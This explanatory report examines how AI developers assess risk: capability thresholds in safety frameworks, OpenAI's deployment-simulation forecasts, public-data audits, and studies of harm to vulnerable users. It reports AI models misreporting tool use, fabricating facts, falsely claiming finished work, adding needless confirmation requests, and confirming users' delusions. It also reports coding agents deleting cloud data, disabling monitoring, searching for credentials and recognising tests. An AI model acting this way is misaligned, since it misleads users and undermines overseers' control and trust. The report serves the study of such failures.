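| Code of Practice | Whoever the developer's scenario names | Sets the tools and products to test | Tested under adversarial pressure | Estimate required, but words are enough |
| Anthropic | Science graduates, well-resourced teams, state-backed users, insiders | Reliance on AI counts towards the sabotage threshold | Must withstand stronger actors at higher thresholds | Discussed in regular risk reports |
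| OpenAI | Novices and experts in biology and chemistry; skill mostly unstated for cyberattacks | Trusted users can count as a safeguard | Largely off in capability tests, then assessed separately | Assessed for each deployment, with no numerical limit |
| Google DeepMind | Low- to medium-resourced actors for weapons | Small | Assessed once a model reaches a critical level | Part of the definition of the levels |
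| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Whoever the developer identifies | Outside its scope | Assessed before release | Compared with the risk without the model |

### Why the frameworks start with capability

Apart from Anthropic's sabotage threshold, these frameworks mostly set their limits by what someone could do with a model rather than what people usually do with it. The main reason is that very few people may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Code of Practice lists this "asymmetric impact" among the features that can make a risk systemic.

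Suppose one user in 100 million wants to make a biological weapon. A service with a billion users would have ten such users. If they chatted as often as everyone else, a random sample of 250,000 conversations would have about a one in 400 chance of containing at least one of theirs.

Developers study samples of that size. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If the 0.002% applies to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations. A study like this can show what voters ask a chatbot, but it would be very unlikely to find the ten people in the example.

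Usage data also describes only past use. OpenAI calls experience from earlier deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but notes that a new kind of harm may require significant safeguards before it first happens. For example, when a model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon, there will be no record of novices using it that way.

Defining risk tiers by capability is also more practical. A developer can already test whether its model can break into a realistic computer network, but it has no comparable test for how many people would like to do so. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, which favours capability even where the number of attackers matters just as much.

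This focus leaves out a great deal of misuse, so a developer can follow its framework and still release a product that thousands of people predictably abuse. The sexualised images that people made with Grok harmed many individuals but would not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The Code does tell signatories to consider child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images when they look for systemic risks, but neither is among the four risks they must always assess. Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

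### What happens to likelihood?

One objection to capability thresholds is that they cover only some of the terms in expected harm. Capability tests provide evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the type of danger chosen largely determines the damage, but neither gives the number of attempts.

Two services could run the same biology model, one free to 500 million people and the other open only to 20,000 researchers whose identities the developer has checked. If one person in 10 million in each group wanted to build a weapon, the expected number of such users would be 50 on the free service and 0.002 on the restricted one, a 25,000-fold difference. Checking identities should widen the gap further. The model's capability is the same on both services, so it crosses the same threshold. The frameworks account for the difference in users only later, when the developer argues that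 restricted access is an adequate safeguard.

OpenAI gives little weight to likelihood when it first chooses which dangers to track. Its rules require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means only that someone can identify a causal path from the model to the harm, so an attack could qualify whether many groups are eager to try it or nobody has ever wanted to.

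The frameworks do address likelihood at later stages. OpenAI says it evaluates how likely severe harm is in the context of a deployment. The Code lists the number of users and the number and motivation of malicious actors as possible sources of risk. It also requires signatories to estimate probability, but they can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, the model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, is low. It also judges such behaviour less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company. Readers can't add up words like "low" or check them against later events, as they could with numbers.

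The choice of actor also includes a rough guess about how many people might attempt an attack. Far more people have a science degree than belong to a well-funded weapons team, so a model that helps graduates gives many more people the chance to try. Anthropic stated such a guess in its policy's change log for May 2025, when it stopped requiring its security standard of the time to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, was more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that few employees might be capable of stealing a model. This is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy.

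Leaving frequency vague can also make a developer too cautious. If it designs its filters for attackers who are very rare, it will mostly block students, doctors and security researchers. None of the capability thresholds takes their refused requests into account. Anthropic allows for this elsewhere, by exempting some trusted users from its filters and by requiring its risk reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. To make that comparison properly, it would need to know roughly how many attackers and how many legitimate users its filters affect.

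## How can behaviour in typical use be predicted before release?

Expected harm depends partly on how often a model misbehaves in everyday use, for example by inventing a source or claiming to have finished a job it never started. A developer can measure those rates after release by sampling users' conversations, but before release there are none to sample.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, include results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models tended to fail. The results show whether a new model still has the old weaknesses. However, OpenAI cautioned when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

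A model's failure rate on test prompts can differ greatly from its failure rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable answers to 6.7% of the Challenging Prompts about sexual content, but only about 0.11% of its replies in real use contained disallowed sexual content. The model handled every Challenging Prompt about non-violent crime acceptably, but after release it helped with such crimes in about 0.011% of its replies.

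The same researchers, who work at OpenAI, propose a more direct method called deployment simulation. They replay real past conversations, using an unreleased model to generate new responses, and count how often it misbehaves. This resembles Musa's advice to test software in the way people will use it, except that the developer doesn't have to describe that use because it already has a sample.

### Replaying old conversations

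The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated auditor reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
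4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for its graders, which are AI models that label each reply. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. The developer can publish the forecasts and use them in deciding whether to release the model.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

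Fixing the graders in advance stops the developer from adjusting its definition of misbehaviour until the forecast looks right.

Suppose someone has asked the current model three questions about a tax return and then asks it to check a total. The new model receives the exchange, including the current model's three answers, and writes only the fourth answer. If the new model would have answered the first question differently, the user might never have asked for the check. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, so they simulated only one.

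The developer samples messages rather than people, so someone who sends ChatGPT 50 messages a day is 50 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends one. The results are rates per reply, and a heavy user could run into a behaviour several times a year even if it occurs in only 100 of every 100,000 replies.

### Which conversations went into the study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after an automated process had removed account details and other identifying information. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations used the models' "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

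The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background. For these nine, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before a reply. This let them distinguish honest mistakes from cases where the model had already written that a claim was false.

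The study left out a lot of traffic:

- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses;
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the researchers studied separately;
- OpenAI's own employees;
- conversations with file attachments, which the researchers could not yet process.

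These gaps are unlikely to be random. A person with something to hide has a reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, and anyone automating abuse at scale would probably use the API. The restriction to Thinking models also matters, because OpenAI said in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings since these cover the vast majority of use. The forecasts therefore describe only part of ChatGPT use, and the harm rate across all use of OpenAI's models could be higher or lower.

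### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. GPT-5.4 is a better test than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 because the forecasts for those models were retrospective.

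A developer may first want to know whether a given problem will get better or worse. The researchers simulated both the old model and the new one and compared the two rates. Across the three upgrades, 13 of the rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. When the researchers included behaviours that Challenging Prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

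There were only thirteen cases, and three of the six that Challenging Prompts got wrong were about extremism. No model in the study gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so Challenging Prompts could only predict a tie in those cases, which counted as an error. Without extremism, the simulation has a smaller lead, with 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation also has the practical advantage that nobody has to write or collect a new set of prompts for each kind of misbehaviour.

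Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by 2x. The median error across the three upgrades was 1.5x. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

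| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2x |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5x |
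| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x |

The simulation was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was least accurate in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the forecast would have implied 1,700 cases a day, but the actual rate would have produced 35,200.

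Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, across the 60 combinations of behaviour and model. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

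### The forecast that nothing changes

The data did not support the researchers' registered hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than a no-change forecast, which reuses the old rates.

They scored each forecast with a standard penalty. If the forecast rate is p, and graders flag K of N real replies, then:

**penalty = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N**

The penalty grows quickly when a forecaster predicts that a behaviour will be very rare and it turns out to be fairly common. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

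A few behaviours decided this result. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It did better on lying about tools, by almost as much as it did worse on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The test depends too much on one behaviour to establish which method is better, but nobody has yet shown that the simulation is more accurate overall.

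The researchers point out that the simulation did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most. It beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5x, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a reasonable defence, since a developer mostly wants warning of changes. But a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on behaviours picked because they changed, and before release nobody knows which behaviours those will be.

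A developer needs to know whether to believe a simulation that predicts a big change. Compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 implied a change of at least 1.5x in eight behaviours. Five of those rates moved in the predicted direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose when the simulation predicted a fall. Wrongly predicting a fall is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer who expects a problem to shrink has little reason to work on it. Comparing one simulation with another, as the researchers did when they predicted direction, removes some of this bias.

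The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, beating its estimates on 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues made those estimates by fitting a line between past test scores and past real-world rates. They do not count the result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also disclose that the forecasts they filed before the release did not clearly beat either rival (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts). They corrected a mistyped rate for fabricated facts too, even though the error had favoured their own method.

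### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit found the behaviour. This is perhaps the method's most attractive feature, since hand-picked prompts can only reveal behaviours that someone thought to look for.

The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4 they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. They derived that threshold by assuming, without checking, that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one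 in 200,000 messages, so the method mostly cannot predict failures rarer than that.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. This gives them three rates: one from the old conversations, one from the new conversations and one from actual use. The ratios multiply:

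**forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations ÷ actual rate)**

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second measures the error from the simulation itself, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the environment differs. Suppose the simulation flags 10 replies per 100,000 on old conversations and 12 on new ones, while the actual rate is 36. The change in conversations then accounts for an error of 1.2x and the environment for 3x, which multiply to the full error of 3.6x. The two errors can also partly cancel out if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

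For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5x instead of 21x. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. Problems with tools are harder to fix. Search results change from day to day, and a model that gets an odd result or an error from a tool may behave differently. Calculator hacking is a way of misusing the browser, which may be why an imperfect copy of ChatGPT got this behaviour so wrong.

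The forecast errors came from the simulated environment, which is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't stop people's questions from changing. Still, the study was only a mild test of how the method handles changes in use, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out three months apart in the same product and people probably used them in much the same way. The researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate if a new model could suddenly do much more. For instance, replaying Grok's text conversations would not have shown what people were about to do with its image editor.

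Usage also drifts while a model is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The researchers had sampled the old conversations from a long period, and they now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

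Neither ratio reveals mistakes by the graders. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other replies. It will report about 20 cases per 100,000 replies, half of them false. If it makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast will match the rate measured after release, but both will be about twice the true rate. The checks in step five therefore test whether a developer can predict its graders' verdicts, and someone still has to check separately that those verdicts are right. OpenAI reused graders that it had validated for earlier system cards.

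### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the reply is mostly text. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder because the agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files, servers and network connections that have since changed. The developer can't give the unreleased model access to the live systems either, because it might delete data or leak a password during the test.

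Williams and colleagues got around this by having a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response that the command would probably have produced. It had four aids:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command can get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run many commands;
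- a database of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To measure realism, they showed another model one real and one simulated version of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, the model chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

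However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools, so it may miss some of the simulator's mistakes. The sample also included only tasks for which the researchers could recover the full state of the code. More convincingly, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in simulation as it had when it did the same tasks in reality.

In a separate account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as in kind. Deployment simulation only partly does this, because the agent starts from an earlier model's work and completes just the final turn. The simulation may therefore miss an agent that drifts from its instructions over several days.

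### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI included early versions of these forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and gave them a bigger role in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers a family of models led by Sol. OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 to predict that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health to fall by about 40%.

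OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk, because the absolute rate was still low. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the rise would mean 20,000 more replies with sexual content daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those replies contain, which the rate doesn't measure. Some caution about the statistics is also warranted, because OpenAI used a loose test that would mark about one in ten unchanged behaviours as changed and did not adjust for the number of behaviours it tested.

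OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations to see how faithful the simulation was. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for dishonesty and similar behaviour. But OpenAI did not complete the last step of its method, which was to compare the GPT-5.5 card's forecasts with the model's later behaviour, because it had changed the simulation too much since that card for a fair comparison. It promised to prioritise such checks. Until it carries them out, GPT-5.4 remains the main public test of the forecasts, and readers of later cards have to trust a procedure that has changed since that test.

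The results for coding agents were more worrying. In simulated tasks from OpenAI staff, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off monitoring. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it watched Sol doing real work inside the company, so in this case the simulation roughly matched real use.

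In September OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on 54,218 past Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. Graders flagged 34 serious actions by Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 by Sol (0.135%). A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance alone. However, graders flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

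However, the simulation had become easier to recognise. The judge mistook a simulated Astra task for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model expressed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

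OpenAI treats the result as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of risk to the public. Its engineers are not typical users, because they build software professionally and have unusual access to sensitive systems. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more likely to hold for the public than the 0.063% figure is.

### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

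Outside auditors normally can't replay private conversations, so only the developer can make or check these forecasts. The OpenAI researchers therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these replies had an average error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old, but an auditor who relied on these forecasts would still pick the wrong model in more than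 a third of comparisons.

Results differ greatly between chat and work with tools, which the averages don't show. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with five OpenAI models. For the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little such use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

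Auditors are also at a disadvantage because developers generally do not let outsiders see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from 2.5x to 3.1x in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

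They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

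Surprisingly, models ranked in the same order on old and mostly mundane chats as they did on Petri, a tool built to provoke their worst behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations, but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as making things up. If the score mostly reflects ordinary failings, we can infer little from the agreement about rare and serious misbehaviour. The ranking may also be biased, because an OpenAI model judged both OpenAI's products and those of its competitors. Replacing the judge with an older model hardly changed the ranking, but that model was also from OpenAI.

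Nobody outside the other companies has the real usage rates needed to check the WildChat estimates for their models. WildChat might suit OpenAI's models especially well, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT's predecessors. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to test public collections against their own private data and publish how well the two match. They also call for newer collections with longer conversations and more tool use.

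For now, an auditor can use WildChat to question a developer's claim that its new chatbot is generally better behaved than the last one, or to notice that a problem has become ten times as common. Estimates from WildChat are far too imprecise to check a figure such as 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000. To check that, the auditor would need the developer to run agreed graders on its real conversations and share the counts.

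## What does an average over typical use hide?

An accurate harm rate can still mislead readers. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. Even if that forecast is right, a reader can't tell from it whether the harassing replies reach many users once or a few users repeatedly, or whether they come in the first minute of a conversation or the fifth hour.

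### How many people a small percentage covers

The estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's weekly users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also covers two other warning signs. The numbers of people below again assume 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
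| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The message figure in the first row also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. All the figures are rough, because a detector that catches most real cases will also flag some conversations that are fine. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improve.

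The measured rate of a risk depends heavily on whether a developer counts messages or users. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in one message in 10,000 but in about one user in 1,400, so counting messages gives a rate about one-seventh as high.

Suppose that 0.01% of a chatbot's replies are dangerous. If these are spread evenly, a message with signs of suicidal thoughts has a one in 10,000 chance of getting one. If they all come in response to such messages, which make up 0.05% of the total, the chance is one in five, though the average is still 0.01%.

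In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in real use. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real use had fallen by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after the change.

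The same advice can be safe for one person and harmful for another. Putting all your spare cash toward a credit card debt may be sensible if you have a steady salary, but it could leave someone with irregular work unable to pay the rent. An assessor who reads only the advice will miss that difference.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much such knowledge matters. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, and had professionals in those fields invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for one of these clients.

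The judge scored the answers about 5, which counts as safe, when it had no client profile, but it scored the same answers about 3, or somewhat unsafe, when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable client. Answers to clients with low vulnerability scored 5 or 6. If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and scored 3, while everyone else scored 5.5, the average would be 5.4, which would hide the low scores.

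Users might protect themselves by saying more about their situation. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five facts about the client to each question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile. Choosing the facts more carefully probably wouldn't have helped much, since users said they would share nearly the same facts that the professionals considered most relevant.

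No human experts checked the scores, and an AI judge may mark an answer down simply because the profile describes someone vulnerable. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

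An average over all replies can hide a high failure rate in late replies, because most replies come early. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of early replies and 2% of very late ones, and only 1% of replies come that late. The overall failure rate is about 0.12%. But someone who receives 50 of those late replies has a 64% chance of at least one failure, if the failures are independent.

Single-message tests have the same problem, because a perfect score on opening messages doesn't establish how a model behaves later in a conversation. In one set of trials in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 cases in the most urgent category. Yet when clinicians compared answers in OpenAI's set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o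 may have failed often there. The two tests do differ in more than length.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A model that already gave safe responses 95% of the time could not improve by half, so the later test was presumably harder. The announcement does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

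Danger can also build up across separate conversations. Someone might describe a violent grudge on Monday and ask a question that seems innocent on Thursday, and a grader who sees only Thursday's conversation will pass the answer. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, which spanned several conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

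### Looking for rare harm in ordinary conversations

A developer can also search real conversations for harm that develops gradually. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

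One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief that a network of people was persecuting them. Severe distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations.

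Most of these ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone, not what it did. But 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

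The risk varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all use, which lowered the average.

The average harm rate can fall even when no type of use gets safer. Suppose a service has 100 personal conversations with a harm rate of 8% and 900 technical ones with a rate of 1%, for an overall rate of 1.7%. If the number of technical conversations doubles, the overall rate falls to about 1.4%, although the personal conversations are just as risky as before and the number of harmful conversations has risen from 17 to 26.

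Conversation length also mattered, at least for false beliefs. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe distortion of reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. The pattern for moral judgments was steadier, with people returning repeatedly for verdicts on the same situation.

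The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The Claude model that rated conversations came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The screening step also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the rates too low.

User ratings would not have revealed the problem. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of conversations that people had rated, and found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who had adopted false beliefs also rated their conversations more favourably than average, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

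This limits another method of finding hidden failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for code to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without warning. The method works well for failures that upset the user, such as lost data, but it is much less likely to catch a conversation that pleases the user by confirming a conspiracy theory.

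### When real people replace testers

Assessors usually write clear questions and read the whole answer, but the public often does neither. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK to test how much this matters.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, named the conditions they thought might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

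When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when given the full scenario. Users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest.

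The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

More than half of the overall drop came from users leaving a relevant condition out of their final answers after the model had mentioned it. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users had trouble telling which. Deployment simulation preserves the vague way real users write, but it stops at the model's reply, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

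Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had an AI model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. Medical exam questions were a poor guide too, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario answered correctly.

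An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models had probably written the questions used to test the models alone. That is a fair objection to the conclusion that patients make the models worse. For a risk assessment, though, this difference in who writes the questions is the trial's main lesson, because experienced people also write most test questions.

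The trial's models are no longer current, since the researchers collected data between August and October 2024. But the researchers write in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models used for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems.

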